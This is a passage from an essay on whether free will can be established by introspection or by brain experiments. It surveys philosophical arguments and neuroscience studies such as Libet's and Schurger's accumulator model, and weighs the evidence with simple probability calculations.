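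He is right that the principle is open to doubt, since physicists have not settled whether determinism is true. But although scientists have to explain what people observe, they don't have to accept every description people give of it. Astronomers, for example, must explain why people see the Sun come into view above the horizon at sunrise, but they need not accept that it is travelling round the Earth. Similarly, a theory of choice has to explain why choices seem to have no determining cause, and one explanation is that they have causes people cannot feel.

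### Reid's earlier version

Thomas Reid made a similar argument two centuries earlier. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, part of a 1788 book, he defines a person's liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, he thought people cause some of their actions by exerting this power, and that it is up to them whether to exert it.

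Reid held that everyone has a natural conviction of acting freely, which appears early in life and which people rely on whenever they make plans. He thought God had given people this conviction along with their other faculties, so anyone who called it deceptive would have no reason to trust the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also put the burden of proof on philosophers who deny something that the structure of all languages suggests. Caplan similarly points out that almost everyone praises and blames other people, and says that philosophers took the idea of free choice from ordinary speech.

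But Reid thought that people naturally believe they have the power to choose, not that they perceive it, as Caplan holds. Elsewhere in the same book, he wrote that people are conscious only of what their minds are doing, and that the power behind it is hidden. Reid's view is more cautious, but it depends on there being a truthful creator, and a reader who doesn't believe in one needs another reason to think the belief in freedom is reliable.

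### Causes that people do not feel

The philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought that people believe they are free because they are aware of their actions and desires but not of their causes. In a letter of 1674, he imagined a stone that becomes conscious while flying through the air. Knowing only that it was trying to keep moving, it would think it was flying because it wanted to. He added that a drunk man thinks he is speaking freely when he says things he will later regret.

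Caplan could reply that this only shows how the feeling of freedom might be mistaken, and that sight might be mistaken too. Spinoza's stone is indeed no evidence that earlier causes fix people's choices. But it raises the same question as any failed search does about how likely the searcher was to notice the thing if it was there.

If people felt the cause of a determined choice 90% of the time, feeling no cause would be strong evidence that the choice was undetermined. If they felt it only 2% of the time, feeling no cause would raise a 0.5 probability that the choice was undetermined to only about 0.505.

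People notice some causes of their actions, such as the thirst that makes them drink, but miss others. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters asked. The experiment shows that people can be unaware of an influence on their choices. It is not evidence of determinism, because position affected the choices without fixing them. People also don't feel their nerve cells firing, even those that move their arms. If the state of a shopper's brain fixed a choice, there is little reason to think the shopper would feel it.

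Having the experience all day long adds little evidence, because people rely on introspection every time. Suppose that if choices have determining causes, there is a 0.9 chance that nobody can feel them. A person who starts with a probability of 0.5 that their choices are undetermined can then never raise it above 1/1.9, or about 0.53, however many choices they examine without feeling a cause.

Caplan might answer that he feels himself making the choice, and doesn't just fail to feel a cause. How strongly that feeling supports free will would depend on how often people would have it if earlier causes did fix their choices. To measure that rate, researchers would need choices that both sides agree earlier causes had fixed, and they have none. A determinist who thinks the brain produces the feeling along with the choice expects people to have the feeling just as often as Caplan expects them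 to. On that version of determinism, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the feeling is not evidence for either side.

### What a person can be conscious of

John Stuart Mill objected in 1865 that people are conscious of what they do and feel, but not of what they are able to do. "Consciousness is not prophetic," he wrote. In a passage quoted in *Phenomenal Abilities* (Deery, Bedke and Nichols, 2013), he considered someone who decides against committing a murder. Mill thought this person could have chosen the murder only if their desire to commit it had been stronger than their horror of it. He argued that when people imagine having acted differently, they always imagine having known or wanted something different.

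People know from experience what they are generally able to do. The shopper, for example, knows how to pick up either coat, and so knows that both are within reach. Determinism allows general abilities like this one. A parked car can do 100 kilometres an hour even if the laws of nature guarantee that it will stay parked all day. But libertarians mean the ability to choose differently with everything else exactly the same, including one's thoughts and desires. Nobody has ever been in exactly the same situation twice, so nobody can have learned from experience that they have this ability.

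Libertarians can answer that they are not relying on memory. C. A. Campbell, whom Deery and colleagues also quote, reported that when he introspected, he could not help believing that it was up to him "here and now, quite absolutely" which of two open possibilities he adopted. If Campbell described his experience correctly, Mill was wrong to say that people always imagine a difference in what they knew or wanted. So the two disagreed about what choosing feels like, as well as whether to trust the feeling.

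### Whether anyone else can check

Campbell and Mill could not ask a third person to check whether a choice was free, as they could have for the colour of a coat. Nobody can introspect on another person's choice, and no instrument registers whether it was free, so free choice is not objectively observable. Caplan replies that introspection is "no more subjective" than other evidence, and everyone can carry out the same exercise on themselves. But people who all introspect could all make the same mistake. Detecting the absence of a determining cause by an unrelated method would be stronger evidence than their agreement.

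Caplan describes a thought experiment that might seem to provide a public test. Neurophysiologists devise an equation to predict everything a person will do, accounting for the person's reaction to the prediction. They announce that the person is about to raise an arm. Caplan finds it incredible that anybody would be unable to keep the arm down, and concludes that the mind must be free.

A simple machine could pass the same test. Engineers could build a lamp with a sensor that reads a prediction from a screen, and wire it to do the opposite, so that the lamp goes off if the screen shows "on". Even though they know everything about how the lamp works, they can never show it a correct prediction. They could still write one on paper where the sensor can't read it. The lamp's behaviour is completely determined, so defying an announced prediction is not evidence of freedom. A fairer test would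 use predictions that the person doesn't see until afterwards.

### What people say choosing is like

Philosophers who introspect tend to find what their theories require and assume that others would too. In *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) proposed asking about the experience of people who had no theory to defend.

They found little earlier research. In a 1927 study, Honoria Wells and five others learned the tastes of eight liquids, then chose between two at a time over hundreds of trials and described each choice immediately. Their descriptions were mostly passive, and one person said that a liquid "seemed to draw me". They felt less in control when the two liquids were about equally attractive, and one reported "a great feeling of impotence". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to observe free will in Balaguer's torn decisions, although a choice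 that feels uncontrolled could still be undetermined.

Later in the trials, Wells's subjects began to report an experience of "Self-activity", a concept they knew from studying psychological theories. Wells compared this to a beginner learning to see things under a microscope. Nahmias and colleagues reply that a specimen is there whether or not the beginner can see it, while training in introspection might produce the experience it is supposed to reveal.

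They also surveyed 96 students who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined making a tough decision and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", and said what they would mean by it. Of these, 62 per cent said they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires. Another 35 per cent said they could have done so even if everything had been the same, and 3 per cent chose neither answer. In a separate exercise, twelve people thought aloud while choosing between three apartments. They mostly listed what they liked and disliked, and none mentioned a self that settled an otherwise open choice. The researchers concluded that libertarians have the burden of showing that people have the experiences libertarians describe.

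The apartment exercise is weak evidence because people comparing floors and washing machines would probably not mention the libertarian experience even if they had it. Nahmias and colleagues themselves suggest that the experience may be too ordinary to notice. The survey is stronger evidence, but only against the view that everyone has the experience, since about a third of the students chose the libertarian description.

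Deery and colleagues criticised the survey for several reasons. It asked about past decisions, and people might no longer remember how those decisions felt. It told people to think that they could have chosen otherwise without first asking whether it had felt that way. It also used tough decisions, in which "I couldn't have done otherwise" may express commitment, as in Martin Luther's supposed remark "Here I stand. I can do no other." The students also may not have understood what it means for everything to be the same.

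In their own experiments, they first asked people online whether a choice felt open. Among those asked about a choice as they faced or imagined it, 195 of the 214 whose answers counted said it felt open. They then explained determinism under the name "causal completeness". They said, for example, that if someone replayed the whole past up to Barack Obama's choice of Joe Biden as his running mate, Obama would choose Biden again. People who passed a comprehension test then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that determinism conflicted with what they had said, so an average above 4 means they tended to see a conflict.

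| What people considered | Number of people | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a sled left or right, imagined as happening now | 27 | 4.93 |
| Steering a sled, imagined as many years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities, imagined | 35 | 5.60 |
| Giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities, for real | 37 | 5.78 |
| Giving 50 cents to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity, for real | 40 | 5.85 |
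| Pressing one of two buttons, one of which wins five cents | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which button wins | 38 | 2.66 |

The low rating for not knowing which button wins suggests that people weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters put to them. They saw that ignorance is compatible with determinism, but mostly thought that the openness they had felt was incompatible with it.

However, the wording of the question matters. In the charity and button experiments, people rated whether they "couldn't really have chosen differently" if determinism were true. Someone could agree, whatever their own choice had felt like, because they had just been told that determined events have to happen. Deery and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry and point out that the question about the feeling was worded differently in the sled experiment. When people imagined steering the sled now, they rated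 whether there would be "something mistaken" about how the decision felt. This is the most direct question about experience in the series, and it produced the lowest of the six ratings that lean towards a conflict.

In *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, Honma and Inarimori (2025) review the evidence on whether the experience of deliberating fits determinism, and describe only these two sets of experiments. They make three criticisms of the later set. People recalled their experience only after a lesson on determinism, which may have changed how they remembered it. In the button experiment, the experimenters asked people whether they knew which button would win, but compatibilists who explain openness as uncertainty mean uncertainty about which button one will choose. People could also pass the comprehension test by guessing.

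The test had two true-or-false questions with a second try at each, so someone guessing at random would pass 9 times in 16. Only about 6 per cent of people failed, so few were probably guessing. Misunderstanding is a more serious problem. Honma and Inarimori cite a 2023 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, who questioned people after they had passed a simple comprehension test. About 95 per cent of one group agreed with at least one of four statements implying that people's thoughts and desires have no effect if determinism is true. Determinism does not imply this, since thoughts and desires can be among the determining causes. Agreeing with only one of the four statements is weak evidence of confusion, but the result is a reason not to treat passing a test as proof of understanding.

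There is good evidence that most people feel able to take either option, but the evidence is mixed on whether they feel able to do so with everything else the same. Honma and Inarimori suggest that some people may have a libertarian experience and others may not. Even a unanimous result would only show how choosing feels. Deery and colleagues say they do not regard the experience as evidence that choices are undetermined.

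### Whether introspection can settle what the experience requires

The philosopher Terry Horgan doubts that such questions could succeed, even if everyone understood them perfectly. In *The Phenomenology of Agency and Freedom* (2011), he accepts much of the libertarian's description. When people close a hand into a fist, they feel that they themselves are moving it and that they could refrain. They don't feel a wish push the hand, or feel a wish and then find the hand moving. Someone who gives a wallet to an armed robber still feels that they are moving their own hand and could refrain, so the feeling is a poor guide to whether anyone is coercing them.

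Horgan thinks introspection reliably reveals all this, but not whether determinism would make the experience inaccurate. Understanding a concept mainly involves applying it to particular cases, and people can be good at that without being able to answer general questions about the concept. For example, most people can tell a chair from a stool but struggle to say what makes something a chair. Similarly, they can recognise the feeling of being able to refrain without knowing what would have to be true for the feeling to be accurate.

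Deery and colleagues reply that people's judgments are at least some evidence of what their experience is like, so a critic needs a positive reason to think that people systematically misinterpret it. This is fair, and Horgan and Timmons (2022) offer one in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*. They say people easily confuse not experiencing a choice as caused with experiencing it as uncaused. A black-and-white photograph of a red coat leaves out the coat's colour without showing it as some other colour. The experience of choosing may similarly leave out whether the choice has a determining cause.

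Horgan and Timmons add that people cannot imagine two distinct experiences of choosing, one that leaves out the choice's causes and one that presents the choice as having no causes. Readers who try to imagine both and find no difference cannot tell by introspection which one they have when they choose. A libertarian may say that the difference is plain, but would then have to explain why so many people who introspect carefully miss it.

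The same two philosophers had discussed better ways of studying the experience in *Introspection and the Phenomenology of Free Will* (2011). One is the psychologist Russell Hurlburt's method, in which a beeper goes off at random moments and people note what they were experiencing just before. This could reduce the influence of leading questions. But if Horgan is right, even a perfect record of how choosing feels would not settle whether the feeling is compatible with determinism.

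Horgan, a compatibilist, argues that compatibilism is the best overall explanation of the evidence. He does not claim to know by introspection that it is true. His objection therefore applies equally to compatibilists who say that people can simply feel that their freedom is compatible with determinism.

### Whether the comparison with sight survives

Many philosophers think people obviously can't know by introspection that they have free will, especially in the libertarian sense, and see no need to argue the point. Guillon (2013), in *Van Inwagen on introspected freedom*, says that Peter van Inwagen is one of the few to have argued for it explicitly, and rejects his argument for two reasons. The argument is inconsistent with van Inwagen's own defence of free will, which starts from reflections about morality, and it is inconclusive for anyone unwilling to be sceptical about perception in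 general.

One common form of the objection risks leading to general scepticism. It holds that a person who knows by introspection that a choice was undetermined must also know that no hidden cause fixed it, and that introspection does not seem able to exclude hidden causes. Someone could argue just as well that a person who sees a table must know that they are not dreaming of one, and that sight does not seem able to exclude this. Most people would sooner reject the argument than give up their knowledge of tables. A moral argument for undetermined choices faces the same difficulty, because its conclusion also implies that no hidden cause fixed them.

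Guillon is right that a bare possibility of error does not defeat introspection. But unfelt causes are more than a bare possibility, because everyone already accepts that they affect what people do. Skaer similarly had to rule out that the dots in his platelets were artefacts, because microscopes were known to produce them. People who see a table in good light rarely have a similar reason to suspect that they are dreaming.

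This argument also answers Caplan's claim that any argument against introspection would apply to sight. The argument does apply to sight, whenever people look for something they couldn't see. A glass of water looks the same with or without a few bacteria in it, so seeing none is almost no evidence that the water is clean. That is no reason to distrust eyesight in general. Likewise, a person can trust introspection about pains, thoughts and the feeling that a choice is open, and still doubt that it could detect the absence of a determining cause.

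Horgan and Timmons give a further reason to doubt that people observe their own free will. Seeing colours helps people tell things apart, but an experience that presented choices as uncaused would have no obvious advantage over one that left out the causes. If so, natural selection gives no particular reason to expect that people can sense whether their choices have determining causes.

People who deny free will cannot rely on introspection either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Nahmias and colleagues quote, wrote of a decision that "we do not witness it being made; we witness its arrival." Someone who experiences a decision this way has not observed what produced it, and so has not observed that earlier causes determined it.

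## Testing free will with brain experiments

Introspection cannot show whether a choice had causes that the person did not feel, but brain recordings might. A neuroscientist who could read a choice from someone's brain before that person knew about it would have found a cause that introspection missed. However, the two sides disagree about what free will would look like in a brain, and they need to settle that first.

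### What Sapolsky asks for

In *Determined*, Sapolsky asks believers in free will to find a neuron or brain that produces behaviour in a way "independent of the sum of its biological past", in a passage Fischer quotes. He had described the test more fully in an interview, *On free will or the lack thereof* (Sapolsky, Mikhailova and Friedman, 2022). Suppose someone bends a finger and a particular neuron sets off the movement. A believer in free will would have to show that no other neuron prompted that neuron to fire, and that it would have fired at that moment regardless of the person's sleep, blood sugar, childhood and genes. Sapolsky admitted this was "reductive to a silly extent".

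The philosopher Alfred Mele complained in 2014 that some scientists set the bar for free will absurdly high, and Sapolsky answers in his book that his own bar is "neither absurd nor too high". The two men were partly discussing different standards. Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025) explain in *What Does "Free Will" Mean?* that Mele was criticising scientists who thought free will required an immaterial soul. But they find Sapolsky's bar absurdly high as well. They say they always took it as obvious that things people can't control influence everything people do, and never thought this made free will an illusion.

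To find out what other people think, they asked 197 Americans about five situations. Most said people have free will despite not fully controlling their taste in films (92 per cent), having a gene that makes them 5 per cent more likely to finish college (79 per cent), relying on neurons to see colours (73 per cent), or having seen an advertisement for Hawaii before booking a trip there (87 per cent). In the fifth situation, scientists used a drug and a brain implant to make an honest man decide, irresistibly, to keep a stranger's 20 dollars, and 77 per cent said he did not have free will.

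Sapolsky replies that popular intuitions are a poor test, since whether people think slavery is acceptable, for example, depends on the century they live in. But Vonasch and colleagues were asking what an English phrase means, and how English speakers use it is good evidence of that, even though intuition is a poor guide to morality and biology. Their survey shows that most people think someone can have free will despite some influence from things outside their control. It doesn't show what people think about choices completely determined by earlier causes, because the first four influences were weak or irrelevant to any particular choice, and in the fifth case other people had taken control of the man.

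Fischer objects that Sapolsky does not distinguish being caused from being completely fixed by earlier causes. Sapolsky therefore never considers libertarians who think earlier events cause free choices without fixing them. Fischer also finds no argument in the book against compatibilism, which Sapolsky's definition of free will excludes.

Balaguer makes a similar complaint in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*. He calls a person "Sapolsky-free" if, in at least some of their decisions, nothing in the history of the universe influenced which option they chose. He agrees that nobody is Sapolsky-free, but says Sapolsky has not shown that this is what free will is. Sapolsky answers in a footnote that he means only the parts of history that made the person who they were at that moment. This makes the definition less extreme, but Sapolsky still has to show that it is the right one.

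His better answer is about where desires come from. He agrees that someone in an ice cream shop can order chocolate because they want it, without anyone forcing them. But they didn't choose to want it. A miserable day may have raised their stress hormones and made them unwilling to risk a new flavour, or they may have grown up in a culture that thinks of milk as food for infants. This is a serious challenge to the idea that people deserve blame for what they do, and compatibilists have to answer it. However, it doesn't depend on whether any neuron is a causeless cause, and no brain recording could show whether people must control their desires as well as their actions to deserve blame.

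### Whether a person's history influences choices or fixes them

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, accepts most of Sapolsky's biology but not his conclusion. In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) writes that nobody disputes the influence of evolution, genes, life in the womb and past experience. The evidence for each is statistical, and he says there is no evidence that together they completely determine what a person does. He also points out that the activity of the brain's components varies at random.

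Mitchell argues that people decide by working out in the moment how much each consideration matters. He compares this to sentencing, where judges have to use their judgment because laws and past cases do not settle the right sentence for every crime. A brain likewise could not store the right weights for every situation in advance, because there are too many possible situations. Mitchell concludes that when a person does this weighing for their own reasons, that simply is the person deciding.

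Sapolsky replies that brains don't need such a list because they sort situations into categories. Testosterone, for example, makes an animal aggressive only in the kinds of situations that threaten its status. He adds that a person's history also determines which categories they use, so it does far more than influence their choices.

Neither argument shows whether choices are determined. A chess program can evaluate positions that nobody listed in advance and still always make the same move in the same position. People could likewise judge new situations as they arise and still be fully determined. Sapolsky's categories explain how a determined brain might cope with new situations, but they don't show whether brains are determined.

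The noise is better evidence for Mitchell, though a reliable machine can have noisy parts. A pocket calculator gives the same answer every time even though its voltages fluctuate slightly. Experiments are needed to show whether noise ever changes a person's choice. Sapolsky accepts that the nervous system sometimes "determines that it is a good time for some indeterminism". He compares this to a drama teacher who sets the limits of an improvisation, and denies that it makes anybody free. He may be right, but if chance sometimes settles a choice within those limits, the person's history has not completely determined that choice.

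The psychologist Steven Pinker offers another reason to doubt determinism in a post quoted in Mind Matters' *The Free Will Debate Really Heated Up This Year*. Identical twins raised together share genes and a home, but the correlation between them is only about 0.5. This shows that genes and a shared home do not by themselves determine behaviour. Other causes could still do so, because twins also differ in many small ways, from their position in the womb to the friends they make.

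Sapolsky's statistics have the same limitation. He says in the 2022 interview that each further kind of childhood adversity, such as abuse or poverty, raises the likelihood of serious antisocial behaviour by about 35 per cent. A risk of 10 per cent, for example, would rise to 13.5 per cent, and most such people would still not behave that way. He replies that nobody needs to predict individuals perfectly to see that it is unjust to hold people responsible for biology they can't control. Someone could accept this argument about justice without believing that earlier causes fix every choice.

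### Reading a choice before the person reports it

In the early 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a dot go round a clock face. Afterwards they said where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements. It began more than 500 milliseconds before the movement, while people reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet took this to mean that the brain starts such actions unconsciously.

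In *Free will is not a testable hypothesis*, the philosopher Robert Northcott points out a gap in Libet's original experiment. Libet analysed only trials in which people moved, so he could not tell how often the readiness potential occurred without a movement. If that happened often, the readiness potential would be a poor predictor of movement, even if it preceded every movement. Many of Libet's participants reported feeling an urge to move and then stopping themselves.

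Later experimenters tried to predict what people would do. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues had people lie in a scanner and press a left or right button whenever they wanted. The researchers found activity related to the choice in two brain regions up to 10 seconds before people were aware of choosing. They could use such activity to predict the button correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a similar study in 2013, Soon and others predicted choices about four seconds ahead, with about the same accuracy.

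In 2008, John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers, did not claim to have refuted free will. Medical Xpress (2008) quotes the team as saying "we do not know yet where the final decision is made". The researchers wanted to find out whether a person could still reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

The highest accuracy Northcott reports is 80 per cent, from a 2011 study by Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*. They recorded individual neurons in patients, which gives much more detail than scalp electrodes. The Hospitalist's *Minding Your Brain's Free Will* describes how the patients watched a clock on a laptop, let its hand go round at least once, and pressed a button when they felt the urge. On average they reported the urge 193 milliseconds before pressing. The neurons that changed their activity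 before the reported urge were mostly in areas towards the front and middle of the brain, including one that helps to prepare movements.

The 60 and 80 per cent figures come from different kinds of prediction, so the rise does not show steady progress towards perfect prediction. Soon and colleagues predicted which of two buttons people would choose. Fried's patients had only one button, so the researchers predicted when they would press it. The two predictions differ because a person may be about to press a button without having decided which one.

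Animals also show this kind of early activity. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) predicted actions several seconds ahead from activity across the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Crayfish show a build-up of activity lasting one or two seconds before they move spontaneously. If crayfish have no conscious will, the build-up alone is not a sign that the brain has pre-empted a conscious will.

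### What the readiness potential measures

For more than 40 years after its discovery in 1965, most researchers assumed that the readiness potential was the brain preparing to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that much of it comes from the way researchers average their recordings. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. A standard equation for such a process is

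*x*(next) = *x* + (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise,

where *x* is the level of activity, *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, and Δ*t* is a short step of time. With a weak push, the activity settles a little below the threshold, and the noise determines when it crosses.

Suppose an engineer records the level of a lake that rises and falls with the weather, and notes every time it spills over a dam. The average level in the week before a spill will rise smoothly, because the lake has to rise to spill. But nothing was preparing the spill during that week, and many other times the lake rose just as far and then fell again. Researchers who line up their brain recordings at the moment of movement and average them will find a similar rise.

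Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's experiment to test the model. They chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, then used the same settings to predict the shape of the readiness potential in 14 people. The predicted curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the measured one, from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before movement. This is a stricter test than fitting the model directly to the brain recordings.

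They also played clicks at unpredictable times and told people to press the button as soon as they heard one. If activity drifts all the time, it should sometimes be near the threshold when a click comes, and people should then respond faster. As predicted, the voltage in the half-second before the click had moved further toward a readiness potential before quick responses than before slow ones. Because people could not predict the clicks, this shift could not have been preparation for them.

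In the model, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. People in the experiment reported feeling the urge an average of 152 milliseconds before moving. Libet's gap between the brain's decision and the person's awareness therefore almost disappears, although both figures are approximate and the reports may be inaccurate.

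Two recent studies fit this account. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) conclude in *Probing for intentions* that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, as expected if preparation has not yet begun. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) studied movements made through a brain-machine interface in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, and found that neurons responded at about the moment the felt intention to move began. Neither result rules out that earlier events caused the intention.

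Schurger's model removes an argument against free will but does not provide one for it. Programmers simulate the noise with numbers fully determined by a formula, and the noise in a brain could be determined too. If the brain's noise is truly random, the moment when a person moves depends on chance, which Caplan would not count as freedom.

### Choices that matter

Participants in Libet's task have no reason to move a hand now rather than two seconds later, which makes it an odd test of free will. *Action fluency and conscious intention* cites a definition of voluntary action with four features: the person is conscious of the action, the action is spontaneous, nothing external immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. The movements in Libet's task have the first three features but barely the fourth, which matters most for blame and praise.

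In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice in 18 people. In some trials, people chose which of two charities should receive 1,000 dollars. In others, each charity received 500 dollars whichever button they pressed. People saw and did the same things in both kinds of trial, but took an average of 2.3 seconds when the choice mattered and 1.0 second when it didn't.

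The researchers found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices. For choices that mattered, their first analysis was inconclusive. They then measured the voltage against a later starting point, and the results were about three times as probable if there was no readiness potential as if there was one. They had a reason for the change, since people took longer over these choices and a slow drift could build up, but they made it after getting an unclear result. The slope of the voltage over the last second is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the starting point. For difficult choices that mattered, the data were about 11 times as probable if there was no slope as if there was one, and for easy ones about 3 times as probable.

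Five of the 18 people had a readiness potential with a significant slope even when the choice mattered, compared with 14 when it did not. To check whether longer decision times on choices that mattered explained the difference, the researchers compared the faster half of the group on those choices with the slower half on arbitrary ones, and the difference remained.

So researchers cannot assume that a result about idle button presses holds for choosing a career. But Maoz and colleagues didn't show that important choices have no unconscious causes. They looked for one signal, mainly at one electrode, and could have missed a cause elsewhere in the brain.

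Their best predictor of these choices was a questionnaire in which people had rated the charities beforehand. When the choice mattered, people followed their own ratings 91 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent when they liked one charity much more than the other. For arbitrary choices the figure was 52 per cent. Hardly anyone would say that people lack free will because they give money to the charity they prefer. High accuracy therefore can't refute free will by itself, and it matters what the prediction is based on.

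### What 60 per cent accuracy shows

Aaron Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz argue in *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* (Scientific American) that a prediction with 60 per cent accuracy may reflect only a tendency to favour one button. They also warn that some ways of processing the data let information from after the decision leak into the data from before it, which would make the earlier brain activity look more predictive than it is.

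Prediction accuracy alone does not show whether early brain activity fixes a choice or only influences it. In one imaginary brain, activity ten seconds beforehand fixes which of two buttons the person will press. The scanner reads this activity correctly in one trial out of five and the researchers guess in the rest, so they are right in 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6 of the trials. In a second imaginary brain, the early activity only inclines the person towards one button, and the person follows the inclination 60 per cent of the time. The scanner reads this activity perfectly, so the researchers are again right in 0.6 of the trials.

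The table below shows how much such results should change anyone's mind. Its figures are assumed for illustration, and the last column starts from a probability of 0.5 that earlier brain activity fully determines choices.

| Result | Probability of the result if choices are fully determined | Probability of the result if they are not | Updated probability that they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present scanner reaches about 60% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
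| Present scanner fails to reach 99% | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Much better scanner reaches 99% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Much better scanner fails to reach 99% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The present scanner's results give neither side much support. A determinist can't cite 60 per cent accuracy as proof, and a libertarian can't cite the 40 per cent of choices it fails to predict, because a coarse instrument would miss many choices even if they were all completely determined. Either side would have reason to change its mind only if the scanner were good enough to have a fair chance of near-perfect prediction.

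The 60 per cent result is strong evidence against a narrower claim, that nothing in the brain before the conscious decision is connected with which button people press. If that were true, researchers would predict the button correctly half the time in the long run. They would get at least 60 out of 100 presses right only about 3 per cent of the time, and would almost never get at least 600 out of 1,000. But Mitchell and most other believers in free will don't make this claim.

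Schurger, Roskies and Maoz also want a high standard of evidence because wrongly denying free will would be harmful, and they mention desperate letters from the public. Like the harms of other errors, this affects what neuroscientists should announce, but not how probable free will is.

### Whether any experiment could decide

Sapolsky and Mitchell have trouble naming a result that would change their minds about free will. In a 2023 New Scientist article quoted in Mind Matters, Sapolsky repeats his demand to be shown neurons that would have done the same thing whatever the person's history. Mitchell calls this standard impossibly high, because reasons are past causes and a being without any would behave at random. But he also finds it difficult to think of an experiment that would disprove his own view.

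Northcott argues that this is no accident, at least for free will as incompatibilists define it. To confirm that kind of free will, neuroscientists would have to find a conscious decision whose brain activity was not completely determined by earlier physical causes. For many decisions, they know of no causes that completely determine the brain activity, but they would have to show that no such causes exist.

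Scientists do prove absences of this sort elsewhere. They compared vaccinated with unvaccinated children and established that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. They can seal a radioactive atom in a box to rule out an outside cause of its decay. But neuroscientists can't compare people who have brain activity with people who have none, or isolate a decision from the rest of a living brain. Northcott thinks they would instead need to explain every physical event among the brain's neurons, which they are far from able to do.

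Refuting incompatibilist free will, he argues, would require predicting actions perfectly, or nearly so, before people were aware of deciding. Otherwise a believer could say that free will accounts for whatever the predictions missed. He doubts that anyone will manage this. The best models of neurons and decisions give only probabilities, and some neuroscientists think that brains use randomness to try out new options. The brain may also be chaotic, which means that tiny differences in its starting state would grow until they changed the outcome. If so, no one could make the necessary predictions even if the brain were completely deterministic, because no one can measure its starting state exactly.

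Failure to predict would not confirm free will either. A model may be probabilistic because the brain is, or because the model leaves out some of the causes.

Even perfect prediction might not be enough to refute free will. Northcott imagines people who always do their duty and would be both predictable and free. Mele has suggested that when the delay is short, a person may have decided freely and become aware of the decision partway through. Northcott sets these objections aside because they would only make refutation harder, and his argument works without them.

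He also considers 99 per cent accuracy, which might shake some believers. He argues that 80 or 90 per cent would change few minds and that 99 per cent is a fantasy, so researchers will not get evidence strong enough to change many minds. He accepts that this could change in the distant future, but sees no particular reason to expect it.

Northcott is right about present experiments, but perfect prediction is not the only evidence for determinism. Nobody can predict where a falling leaf will land, yet most people believe that wind and gravity determine where it goes, because physicists have tested the laws in simpler cases. Neuroscientists could also support determinism by testing how small groups of neurons work and showing that nothing new happens in larger ones. Northcott limits his argument to research on human decisions and leaves aside discoveries about whether the universe is deterministic,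 so his title claims more than his argument shows.

His argument also doesn't apply to compatibilist free will, which people can often test by finding out whether someone acted under coercion. But he thinks no experiment could show whether compatibilists or incompatibilists are right about what free will is.

### The coincidence argument

Pereboom thinks physics already provides evidence against one kind of free will. Some libertarians believe in agent causation, the view that a person causes a free choice directly and that earlier events do not determine it. Suppose the laws of physics are indeterministic and give only the probability of each movement in a person's brain and body. If people make choices independently of those laws, Pereboom argues, it would be a wild coincidence for their choices to occur exactly as often as the laws predict. He takes the lack of any observed departure from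 the laws as strong evidence that agent causation does not occur.

Suppose physicists could calculate that people in a certain brain state have a 0.5 chance of choosing the left button. They record 10,000 such choices and find that between 49 and 51 per cent are for the left. If physical laws alone govern the choices, the probability of a result in this range is about 0.95. If free agents settle the choices, and every rate of choosing left from 0 to 100 per cent is equally probable, the probability is about 0.02. The result would therefore favour the hypothesis that the laws alone govern the choices by roughly 48 to 1.

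The weak point is the assumption that free agents might choose left with any frequency. The philosophers Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke, who have both defended agent causation, hold that no observation could distinguish a world with agent causation from an indeterministic world without it. If free agents would match the physical probabilities anyway, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the match is no evidence either way. But O'Connor and Clarke then need to explain why agents who are free to depart from the probabilities never do. Perhaps the same reasons and desires shape both the brain state and the agent's choices, though that would explain a rough match better than an exact one.

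Northcott considers the question untestable because defenders of agent causation remain unpersuaded and are not clearly irrational in doing so. But whether people change their minds is a separate question from whether the evidence should move them. A casino can show that a die is loaded by counting the results of many throws, without predicting any of them. In principle, neuroscientists could run a similar test by comparing the frequencies of choices with the physical probabilities, even though noise prevents perfect prediction.

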